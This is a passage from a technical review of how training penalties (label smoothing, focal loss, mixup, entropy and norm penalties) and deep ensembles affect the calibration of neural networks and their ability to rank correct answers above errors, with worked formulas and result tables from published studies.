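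*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that learning a probability distribution over the network's weights, instead of a single value for each, automatically produces label smoothing that varies from one example to the next. It also describes an earlier scheme that smooths confident examples more and uncertain ones less. Since the uneven push grows with $\alpha$, that scheme could do the most damage among the most confident answers, which are the ones a selective classifier relies on.

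*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on selective prediction for rare diseases, objects that logit normalisation requires labelled data and that there is no way to tell in advance which networks would need the method. The work of Xia and colleagues partly answers this, because a network trained with label smoothing is a good candidate. But papers often omit label smoothing when describing training, so a test on a few hundred labelled examples is safer. Even that may be difficult when labels are scarce, as they are for rare diseases.

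In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) object more generally that any score computed from the logits alone has the same limitation as softmax confidence, because it cannot respond to differences in the network's features that do not reach the logits. However, they note that in a Vision Transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes, the logits can preserve all the information in the features. In that case, information is lost when the logits are reduced to one number, and a different number can keep different information. Cattelan and Silva's results on the 58 networks they improved show that a score based only on logits can beat softmax confidence.

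## Focal loss, mixup and entropy penalties

Label smoothing is one of several changes to training that lower a network's confidence. Researchers often compare it with an entropy penalty, a norm penalty on the logits, focal loss and mixup. All of these have improved calibration in published tests, but most have also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, to widely varying degrees.

### Four ways to flatten the output

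Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. The entropy penalty subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the entropy from the ordinary loss, which gives

$$-\log p_y + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Very confident outputs now cost something. With two classes and $\beta = 0.5$, the two terms balance when the correct class has a probability of about 0.90, and training pushes any higher probability back down.

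A norm penalty acts on the logits instead. The usual version adds the sum of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm, with a strength $\rho$:

$$-\log p_y + \rho \sum_{k=1}^{K} |z_k|$$

Small logits have small gaps between them, so the softmax probabilities stay closer together. With two classes and $\rho = 0.05$, the balance point is 0.95.

Focal loss comes from object detection, where researchers devised it for data in which some classes are far more common than others. It multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight that shrinks as the network learns the example:

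$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, an example whose correct class has probability 0.90 gets a weight of 0.001, and one at 0.20 gets 0.512.

Mixup leaves the loss alone and changes the data. It blends two random training examples, and their labels, in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup draws a new random proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so a network that predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.99 is overconfident.

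The table compares how strongly each method raises the logit of the correct class in a two-class network. A negative number means training lowers the logit. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the easy example and 0.20 on the hard one, which it misclassifies. For the norm penalty, the two logits have opposite signs. For mixup, the probabilities are the network's outputs on a blend that contains 70% of the example.

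| Training | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.010 | 0.800 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.040 | 0.750 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | −0.013 | 0.911 |
| Norm penalty, $\rho = 0.05$ | −0.040 | 0.850 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.000 | 0.904 |
| Mixup, $\lambda = 0.7$ | −0.290 | 0.500 |

Training with hard labels keeps slowly raising confidence on the easy example. Every other method removes or reverses this effect. On the hard example, the entropy and norm penalties act in the same direction as the ordinary loss, because flattening a wrong prediction takes probability away from the wrong class.

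Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), bring out the family resemblance by splitting the loss for label smoothing in two. It equals $1-\alpha$ times the ordinary loss plus $\alpha$ times a term that is lowest when all classes have the same probability. For focal loss they cite a bound,

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y \;\ge\; -\log p_y - \gamma H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy. They conclude that using focal loss has the effect of adding an entropy penalty. The bound is correct, but it doesn't make the two equivalent. The upward push from focal loss on the correct class works out as

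$$(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\bigl[(1-p_y) - \gamma\, p_y \log p_y\bigr]$$

which is never negative. On any single training example, then, focal loss only stops rewarding confidence, whereas an entropy penalty punishes it.

Focal loss flattens the output where labels are uncertain. With two classes and $\gamma = 3$, a network that minimised it perfectly would give a confidence of 0.53 when the true probability is 0.60, 0.65 when it is 0.90, and 0.78 when it is 0.99. The confidences are still in the same order as the true probabilities, so here too lower confidence alone cannot explain worse separation of easy from hard inputs.

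### Side-by-side tests

Singh and colleagues trained networks with hard labels, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, mixup and focal loss, then measured ECE and AUROC. Their paper has also circulated as *On the Dark Side of Calibration for Modern Neural Networks*. All figures below are percentages, and the CIFAR figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, VGG-16: ECE | AUROC | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121: ECE | AUROC | ImageNet, ResNet-50: ECE | AUROC |
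|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 4.80 | 90.90 | 8.47 | 87.07 | 3.37 | 86.78 |
| Label smoothing | 3.86 | 75.96 | 8.22 | 81.36 | 5.86 | 85.14 |
| Entropy penalty | 4.32 | 88.28 | 6.10 | 86.78 | 2.02 | 86.41 |
| Mixup | 3.75 | 84.38 | 3.55 | 85.80 | 1.78 | 86.45 |
| Focal loss | 3.48 | 84.50 | 3.06 | 86.59 | 8.21 | 85.17 |

Hard labels gave the highest AUROC in all three columns. Label smoothing lowered AUROC the most. On CIFAR-10, it improved ECE by less than one point but reduced AUROC by 15 points. The Brier score still improved, from 10.92 to 10.47, so a researcher who checked only accuracy, ECE and the Brier score would have preferred the smoothed network on all three.

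The entropy penalty usually did little harm, but it was also the weakest correction on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues suspect that their penalty was mild. This complicates any ranking of the methods, because each has its own strength setting and a gentle version of one may look better than a harsh version of another.

The effect of focal loss varied with the network. On CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC by more than six points for the VGG-16, 1.4 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.4 points for a DenseNet-121. Hard labels did not always do better. The entropy penalty raised the DenseNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 92.12% to 92.83%, and mixup and focal loss both matched hard labels for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

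Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a norm penalty in place of the entropy penalty, again with three runs of each network. These are their results for a 110-layer ResNet. The middle column gives the share of wrong answers that pass a threshold set to keep 95% of the right answers, so lower is better.

| Training | CIFAR-10: AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10: wrong answers let through (%) | CIFAR-100: AUROC (%) |
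|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 90.13 | 43.33 | 84.91 |
| Label smoothing | 81.41 | 45.98 | 82.40 |
| Mixup | 86.21 | 40.71 | 84.60 |
| Focal loss | 90.66 | 41.40 | 84.63 |
| Norm penalty | 88.15 | 43.68 | 82.08 |

The half-point gain from focal loss is probably noise. An earlier edition of the study, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), reported 90.76% for hard labels and 90.70% for focal loss in the same comparison, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points. On the other two networks in the later edition, focal loss was slightly worse than hard labels. A tie is still a good result given how much focal loss improved calibration. In the earlier edition, it cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 1.60%, compared with 2.97% for mixup.

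In the mixup row, AUROC fell by four points, but the network accepted slightly fewer errors at the 95% threshold than it did without mixup. The same thing happened with the WideResNet and the DenseNet. This can happen if mixup leaves the low end of the confidence ranking intact but puts more errors among the most confident answers. Training with mixup would then do no harm when only the most doubtful cases are sent to a human, but it would make a small set of the most confident answers much less reliable.

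Higher accuracy can improve AURC even when confidence ranks errors less well, as mixup shows on CIFAR-100. It improved the ResNet's AURC from 0.0891 to 0.0874, but worsened its excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the network's accuracy, from 0.0497 to 0.0534. The network made fewer mistakes, but its confidence scores were worse at separating them from correct predictions.

### Why the harm differs between datasets

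In Singh and colleagues' tests, label smoothing lowered AUROC by 15 to 20 points on CIFAR-10, 2 to 6 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet. They suspect that a penalty does less harm to networks that fit their training data less closely, citing training accuracy with hard labels of 99.99% on CIFAR-10, 99.4% on CIFAR-100 and 77.9% on ImageNet.

The pushes in the first table suggest how this could work. When a network classifies every training example correctly, nearly all of them resemble the table's easy example, and the penalty mostly pushes them towards the same confidence. On ImageNet, about 22% of the training images were still misclassified at the end of training. The ordinary loss remains strong on those images, and the entropy and norm penalties add to it.

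Training accuracy cannot fully explain the damage, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks both fit their training images almost perfectly, yet the damage on CIFAR-10 was several times as large. Their test accuracy differed more, at about 94% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and mostly between 70% and 80% on CIFAR-100. A more accurate network needs its confidence lowered less, so a penalty that suits one dataset may be far too strong for another. Wang and colleagues tested this by training networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the training set grew and accuracy rose, the strength that gave the lowest ECE kept falling for label smoothing, the norm penalty and focal loss.

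Too strong a penalty would also explain why label smoothing and focal loss raised ECE on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues tested the same networks on ImageNet-v2, a set of photographs that other researchers collected by the original procedure but that turned out to be harder. The accuracy of the network trained with hard labels dropped from 76% on ImageNet to 63% on ImageNet-v2. On the harder set, label smoothing reduced ECE from 8.12% to 3.57%, and focal loss reduced it to 4.80%. This is probably because both methods had made the network underconfident on the original photographs, and the same low confidence was about right for the harder ones.

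The small loss of AUROC on ImageNet is only partly reassuring, because AUROC averages over all right answers and can change very little even as mistakes accumulate at the top of the ranking. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing does its damage there.

### Calibrated networks that are hard to recalibrate

If these penalties mainly lower average confidence, temperature scaling can do the same after training with little extra computation. Wang and colleagues therefore tested which networks are best calibrated after temperature scaling. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts in 20 topics. They ran each combination five times. For each penalty they picked the strength with the lowest ECE on the test data, which gives the penalties an unfair advantage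 before scaling.

The table shows ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 3.03 → 0.72 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 20.82 → 3.11 |
| Label smoothing | 1.84 → 1.35 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 5.85 → 5.22 |
| Norm penalty | 1.85 → 1.22 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 13.31 → 2.71 |
| Focal loss | 1.01 → 0.80 | 3.00 → 1.39 | 2.34 → 2.14 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

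Before scaling, hard labels had the worst ECE on every dataset. After scaling, they had the lowest ECE on all three image datasets, although their lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is far too small to matter. The norm penalty had the lowest ECE on 20 Newsgroups. Focal loss also reduced accuracy, which ECE does not measure. At the chosen strengths, it fell from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

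Wang and colleagues argue that the penalties erase information about how hard each example is. They measured hardness by the point in training after which the network always classified an example correctly, since networks tend to learn easy examples first. They then compared the top logits of examples learned early and late. With hard labels, the top logits covered a wide range and partly reflected when the network had learned each example. With label smoothing or the norm penalty, the range was narrower, and the logits of early and late examples largely overlapped. Focal loss narrowed the range less.

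This fits how the losses work. Hard labels put no ceiling on the logits, so an example that the network learns early has many more epochs for its logits to grow. With a ceiling, the logits of early examples stop growing and those of later ones catch up. Measurements during training are consistent with this. When Wang and colleagues picked the best temperature after every epoch, the ECE of networks trained with label smoothing first fell, then began rising again around epoch 10 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. More smoothing made the rise earlier and steeper.

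The ECEs are weaker evidence of lost information than they appear. If a penalty distorts the relation between confidence and accuracy in a way that no single temperature can correct, ECE stays high even when the ranking is fine. Histogram binning can fit a relation of any shape, and it nearly closed the gap between smoothed and hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's ECE was 2.54% after temperature scaling but 0.94% after binning, compared with 0.74% for hard labels. The logits of early and late learners, together with the AUROCs that Singh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured, are better evidence that the ranking has lost information.

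Wang and colleagues also tried an inverse focal loss, $-(1+p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$, which gives more weight to examples that the network already gets right. It usually made ECE worse before scaling, but after temperature scaling it beat hard labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which shows that a more overconfident network can end up better calibrated. It did not beat hard labels on SVHN or 20 Newsgroups, and with binning there was no clear pattern.

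### Can calibration help to find errors?

In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) dispute the conclusion that calibration harms error detection, arguing that the usual methods overcorrect. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with hard labels was overconfident by their signed measure, while training with either label smoothing or focal loss made it underconfident.

Their own method works after training. It measures the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each class, then raises the temperature for overconfident classes and lowers it for underconfident ones:

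$$T_k = T\,(1 + \gamma\, m_k)$$

$m_k$ is the gap for class $k$, scaled by the largest gap, and $\gamma$ is a single fitted number that sets how much the classes differ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ in focal loss). They tested error detection by ranking answers by output entropy, removing the most uncertain and measuring accuracy on the rest. On Tiny-ImageNet, only their method and plain temperature scaling did better than the uncorrected network. Their method was the most accurate when about 15% to 40% of inputs were removed.

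So a correction can help find errors, but these results do little to show that training penalties can. In the same test, label smoothing had the best accuracy when the network answered everything but fell behind once 5% of the inputs were removed. A variant of focal loss kept up with temperature scaling until about 20% were removed, then dropped below label smoothing. Ao and colleagues present these results as curves for one network, without AUROCs or a spread over repeated runs, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

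In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) claim that a newer training method, NeSCal, improves both properties. It penalises differences between the network's outputs on similar training examples instead of penalising confidence. After a warm-up period, NeSCal links each example to the ten nearest others in the network's internal features and adds a term to the loss that measures how far apart the probabilities of linked examples are.

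Averaging the confidences of two neighbours helps only under certain conditions. Let $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$ be the true chances that the two answers are right, and let $e_i$ and $e_j$ be the errors in their confidences. If the network predicts the same class for both, averaging lowers the expected squared error exactly when

$$(\eta_i - \eta_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_i - e_j)^2\bigr]$$

with the expectation taken over repeated training runs. If an easy input sits next to a hard one, the left side is large and averaging makes things worse. And if both confidences are too high by the same amount, the right side is zero, so averaging cannot help. That shared overconfidence is what a temperature can remove, which is why Horowitz and Gal expected the two methods to work well together.

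The table compares NeSCal with hard labels and six other training losses by negative log-likelihood on test images after temperature scaling, where lower is better. Three of the other losses, MMCE, MDCA and s-AvUC, add an explicit calibration term. Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration error, so the remaining differences mostly reflect accuracy and how well the probabilities distinguish between inputs.

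| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.186 | 0.158 | 0.849 | 0.807 | 1.442 |
| Label smoothing | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.895 | 0.837 | 1.456 |
| Focal loss | 0.181 | 0.157 | 0.845 | 0.768 | 1.495 |
| MMCE | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.863 | 0.831 | 1.461 |
| MDCA | 0.186 | 0.168 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 1.410 |
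| s-AvUC | 0.186 | 0.164 | 0.848 | 0.821 | 1.407 |
| NeSCal | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 1.410 |

Label smoothing is worse than hard labels in every column, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but focal loss matches or beats hard labels on both CIFAR datasets, which conflicts with their results. The choice of strength may explain this, since Horowitz and Gal selected it by log-likelihood on validation data, while Wang and colleagues selected it by ECE and chose settings that lowered accuracy by several points. The explicit calibration losses help little on CIFAR after temperature scaling, and MMCE is worse than hard labels throughout. Scaling also narrowed the range of ECE across all methods on CIFAR, from 2.2%–6.3% to 0.5%–1.1%.

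The harm from label smoothing seen on images does not occur on every dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, a text dataset, label smoothing had a log-likelihood loss of 0.636 after scaling, well below the 0.731 of hard labels.

Horowitz and Gal report that NeSCal improved both AUROC and AURC for detecting errors, compared with hard labels, in all five image settings. This is the most direct sign so far that a loss designed for calibration can also improve separation, though it comes only from the method's inventors. The gains in log-likelihood depended heavily on the kind of data. Before scaling, they were 8.6% to 11.7% on CIFAR and 3.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, but at most 1.3% on tables and text. Horowitz and Gal suggest that some gains were small because neighbouring predictions already agreed, and others because the network had less freedom to adapt its features.

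## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same task. Like the training penalties, averaging lowers confidence, but it does so on inputs where the networks disagree, so it can change which inputs rank as easy or hard.

### Training and averaging the networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. The user trains $M$ networks with the same architecture, five by default, each on the whole training set and with a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood as its loss. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the random order of their training examples. For a new input $x$, the ensemble's probability for class $k$ is the plain average

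$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}(x)$$

where $p_{m,k}$ is the probability from network $m$. The ensemble's answer is the class with the largest average, and its confidence is that average.

Many older ensembles used bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Their method can also include adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers its small benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

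On ImageNet, they tested ensembles of up to ten Inception networks without this step's effect in question, varying only the number of members:

| Networks | Error rate (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 0.789 |

Two networks gave about half of the improvement that ten did, and five gave almost 90% of it. But computation and memory keep growing with each added network, because every member needs its own training run, copy of the weights and pass over each new input (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024).

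### Why averaging lowers confidence and changes the order

The largest entry of an average never exceeds the average of the largest entries:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. The inequality holds because no member can give the ensemble's answer more probability than it gives its own top class. The two sides are equal when every member has the same top class, so in that case averaging does not lower confidence relative to the average member. A temperature above 1, in contrast, lowers the confidence of practically every answer.

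Here is the probability that three networks give to the ensemble's answer on two inputs, A and B, in a two-class task:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

On B, network 3 predicts the other class with a confidence of 0.80. The members' average confidence is therefore 0.90 on both inputs, so the ensemble's lower confidence on B comes entirely from disagreement among the members. The ensemble ranks A above B, the reverse of network 1's ranking.

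The new order is an improvement only if B is harder than A, and there is some reason to expect that it is. The three networks give two different answers for B, so at least one network must be wrong, whereas all three could be right about A. Inputs on which the members disagree are therefore hard for at least some networks trained this way, even if the ensemble gets them right.

Agreement among the members is much weaker evidence that an input is easy. If 7s with a crossbar are rare in the training set, all the members may classify one as a 2 with high confidence, because they all learned from the same examples. Averaging their predictions then gives the same wrong answer with equally high confidence.

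### Underconfident ensembles

Because averaging lowers confidence, it improves the calibration of overconfident networks and can spoil the calibration of others. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, demonstrated both effects with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
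| Average of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

The single networks were overconfident, and averaging them reduced ECE. Averaging networks that temperature scaling had already calibrated raised it from 2.1% to 13.2%.

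That second result follows almost directly from the inequality. If the members are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their accuracy, here about 71%. The ensemble's mean confidence can be no higher than that, but its accuracy is 78.4%. An ensemble of calibrated members is therefore underconfident by at least its gain in accuracy, and becomes more underconfident as that gain grows. Here the gain accounts for roughly 7.6 points of underconfidence, and the confidence lost where members disagree accounts for the other 5.6 or so.

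Mixup makes an ensemble's underconfidence worse, since networks trained on blended examples are often underconfident even before their predictions are averaged. Rahaman and Thiery studied this mostly on very small training sets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with ensembles of 30 networks. Averaging considerably improved the log-likelihood and the Brier score but seriously worsened ECE.

Their remedy is to average first and fit a single temperature to the result. An averaged prediction has no logits of its own, so the method raises each averaged probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them all to add up to one:

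$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\bar{p}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_{j} \bar{p}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

The fitted temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the correction raised confidence. With $T = 0.5$, for example, the ensemble's confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.84 on input B and from 0.90 to 0.99 on input A. On small training sets, this correction could halve the ECE of an ordinary ensemble while keeping its gains in log-likelihood and Brier score. Training with mixup was clearly worthwhile once they had corrected the confidence.

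Alternatively, all the members can share one temperature, chosen so that their average is well calibrated. This leaves each member slightly overconfident, which offsets the drop in confidence from averaging. Scaling the average is simpler and worked about as well. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping extreme predictions before averaging, did not consistently help. Rahaman and Thiery fit the temperature using as few as 50 held-out examples.

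### How much of the gain is better ranking?

An ensemble can score better than a single network because it is less confident, more accurate or better at ranking inputs. Rahaman and Thiery's figures give a rough idea of the contribution from lower confidence. Going from a single network to an ensemble with a fitted temperature reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.40, from 1.17 to 0.770. Fitting a temperature to the single network achieved 0.10 of that reduction. About three quarters of the gain therefore required more than rescaling a single network, but we can't tell from the log-likelihood how much of it came from accuracy and how much from ranking.

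Rabanser and Papernot used excess AURC to measure ranking. Their CIFAR-100 experiment, in which temperature scaling hardly changed excess AURC, also included ensembles of five networks. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the figures:

| Network | Excess AURC: single | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | ECE: single | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
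| Small convolutional network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

The ensembles had between 16% and 24% less excess AURC than the single networks. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the reduction to reordering.

But higher accuracy could explain much of it, because excess AURC itself still depends on accuracy. For a random ranking in a large test set, it equals

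$$-a \ln a$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. This is 0.244 at an accuracy of 70.8% and 0.191 at 78.4%, the two accuracies that Rahaman and Thiery reported on CIFAR-100. An ensemble with that gain in accuracy would have 22% less excess AURC even if its ranking stayed equally far, in proportion, from random and from perfect. With the smaller gain that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got from five networks on ImageNet, the reduction would be 12%. The thesis lists no accuracies beside its excess AURCs, so the table can't settle how much of the improvement is reordering.

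Another experiment by Rabanser and Papernot shows that this is a real concern. They compared two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions, using the softmax confidence of the first answer token, and concluded that the larger model had a smaller gap to a perfect ranking. Dividing each excess AURC by its value for a random ranking, as Cattelan and Silva do, gives the last column here:

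| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | Excess AURC | Relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 billion parameters | 56.2 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 12 billion parameters | 68.9 | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 4 billion parameters | 59.6 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 12 billion parameters | 74.5 | 0.082 | 0.37 |

By this measure, the larger model ranked its answers no better on the science questions and slightly worse on MMLU. The entire reduction in excess AURC came from higher accuracy.

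In a more direct test, Rabanser and Papernot checked whether a second network could predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence did. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images, then used the other 20% to train a small network to predict from the ResNet's internal features whether each answer was wrong. They tracked how much the small network's advantage over the ResNet's confidence grew during training. On CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, the advantage grew substantially for single networks, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed close to zero for ensembles. On CIFAR-10 it stayed close to zero for every method.

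This suggests that an ensemble's confidence leaves less room for improvement, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers measured the advantage by squared error, which falls with better calibration as well as better ranking. Second, the small network received the average of the ensemble members' features. Separately trained networks order their features differently, so a feature that responds to wheels in one network may be averaged with one that responds to sky in another. The small network may have failed on ensembles because this averaging made its input less informative.

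### Can one larger network do the same?

Some of an ensemble's advantage may come from using more parameters. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084, and their image-by-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81.

Some correlation is inevitable, because either alternative has more room to improve on images where the small network does badly. Abe and colleagues therefore compared the result with controls, and found that the improvements from the ensemble and the wider network were about as similar as those from two equally good ensembles would be. They found the same when they replaced the ResNets with an ensemble of VGG-11s, an older design.

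A larger network can therefore improve the probabilities on much the same images as an ensemble. But the Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and separation, so two systems with equal Brier scores may differ in how well they identify their own mistakes. The Gemma results show that a larger model can be more accurate without ranking its answers any better.

Abe and colleagues found only practical reasons to prefer an ensemble to a single network that performs equally well. They still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

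### Does disagreement add anything to the average?

An ensemble also provides a second possible measure of difficulty, the disagreement between its members. Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1 - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,2}}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \mathbb{V}_m[p_{m,k}]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Bigl(1 - \sum_k p_{m,k}^2\Bigr)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}$$

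where $\mathbb{V}_m$ is the variance across members. The table applies this to inputs A and B, and to an input C on which all three networks give the answer a probability of 0.70.

| Input | Disagreement | Average member uncertainty | Ensemble uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The averaged probabilities already reflect disagreement, so the ensemble's confidence is lower for B than for A. A separate disagreement score could help only when the average does not distinguish between two inputs, as with B and C.

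On every input, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the amount of disagreement. On B, the ensemble scores 0.18 instead of 0.43 if its answer is right, and 0.98 instead of 1.23 if it is wrong, an improvement of 0.25 either way. Averaging therefore always improves the Brier score where members disagree, whether or not disagreement helps to find errors.

Many researchers think the two parts measure different things. On this view, C has an ambiguous label, like the sloppy digit that could be a 4 or a 9, while the networks have not learned B well and more training data would settle it. If they are right, disagreement should be higher on unfamiliar data even among inputs with the same average member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. One comparison used CINIC-10, which has the same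 ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images overall. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar data, differing by at most a few per cent. Disagreement therefore added almost no information about whether the data had changed beyond what the members' own uncertainty provided. Abe and colleagues advise caution in using disagreement to distinguish sources of uncertainty.

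Their experiment leaves open whether disagreement helps find errors among ordinary inputs. One could test this by comparing inputs with the same averaged confidence, such as B and C, to see whether the ensemble is wrong more often when its members disagree. Until someone shows that it is, averaged confidence is the natural score to use, because it already includes disagreement and is a probability.

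### Cheaper substitutes

Training five networks often takes too much compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get several predictions from one network. The best-known method is test-time dropout, also called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Test-time dropout keeps doing this on new inputs, runs the network several times and averages the results. Only one network needs training, but each new input still takes several passes.

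Dropout provides only part of the benefit of an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits and house numbers, using as many dropout passes as there were networks in the ensemble. The ensembles had lower error rates and better log-likelihoods and Brier scores.

The loss of confidence carries over to dropout and SWAG, even when it is unwelcome. SWAG estimates a distribution over the weights from the later part of a single training run and draws networks from it. Rahaman and Thiery tested both methods, training with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets. The table compares the average ECE of 20 individual models with the ECE of their combined prediction.

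| Method | CIFAR-10: individual (%) | CIFAR-10: combined (%) | CIFAR-100: individual (%) | CIFAR-100: combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.17 | 4.36 | 3.34 | 5.49 |
| Test-time dropout | 6.55 | 7.59 | 4.92 | 9.05 |

Combining the predictions made them more underconfident in all four cases, so these substitutes also need a temperature fitted after averaging.

Snapshot ensembles save the network at several points in one training run and average the saved versions' predictions. This avoids extra training but still requires storing and running several networks. The saved versions share a starting point and much of their training, so they are more likely than independent networks to make the same mistakes, and averaging cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

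Other methods share most of the weights between members. In BatchEnsemble, each member multiplies a common set of weights by a few numbers of its own. MIMO trains one network to process several inputs at once, then gives it copies of the same input at test time to get several predictions. Abe and colleagues tested both methods and test-time dropout on shifted data. Like full ensembles, none of them did better there than its performance on ordinary data would predict.

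Sharing weights is especially useful for large pretrained models, because training five from scratch is rarely feasible. Rabanser and Papernot made five versions of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. On both ARC-Challenge and MMLU, averaging the five versions' predictions lowered ECE and excess AURC, while temperature scaling lowered only ECE. Ensemble members can therefore share nearly all their weights and differ enough for averaging to help. Accuracy also affects excess AURC, so it is again unclear how much of the gain comes from better ranking. Part of the gain may also come from the fine-tuning itself, since Rabanser and Papernot describe only the ensemble's members as fine-tuned.

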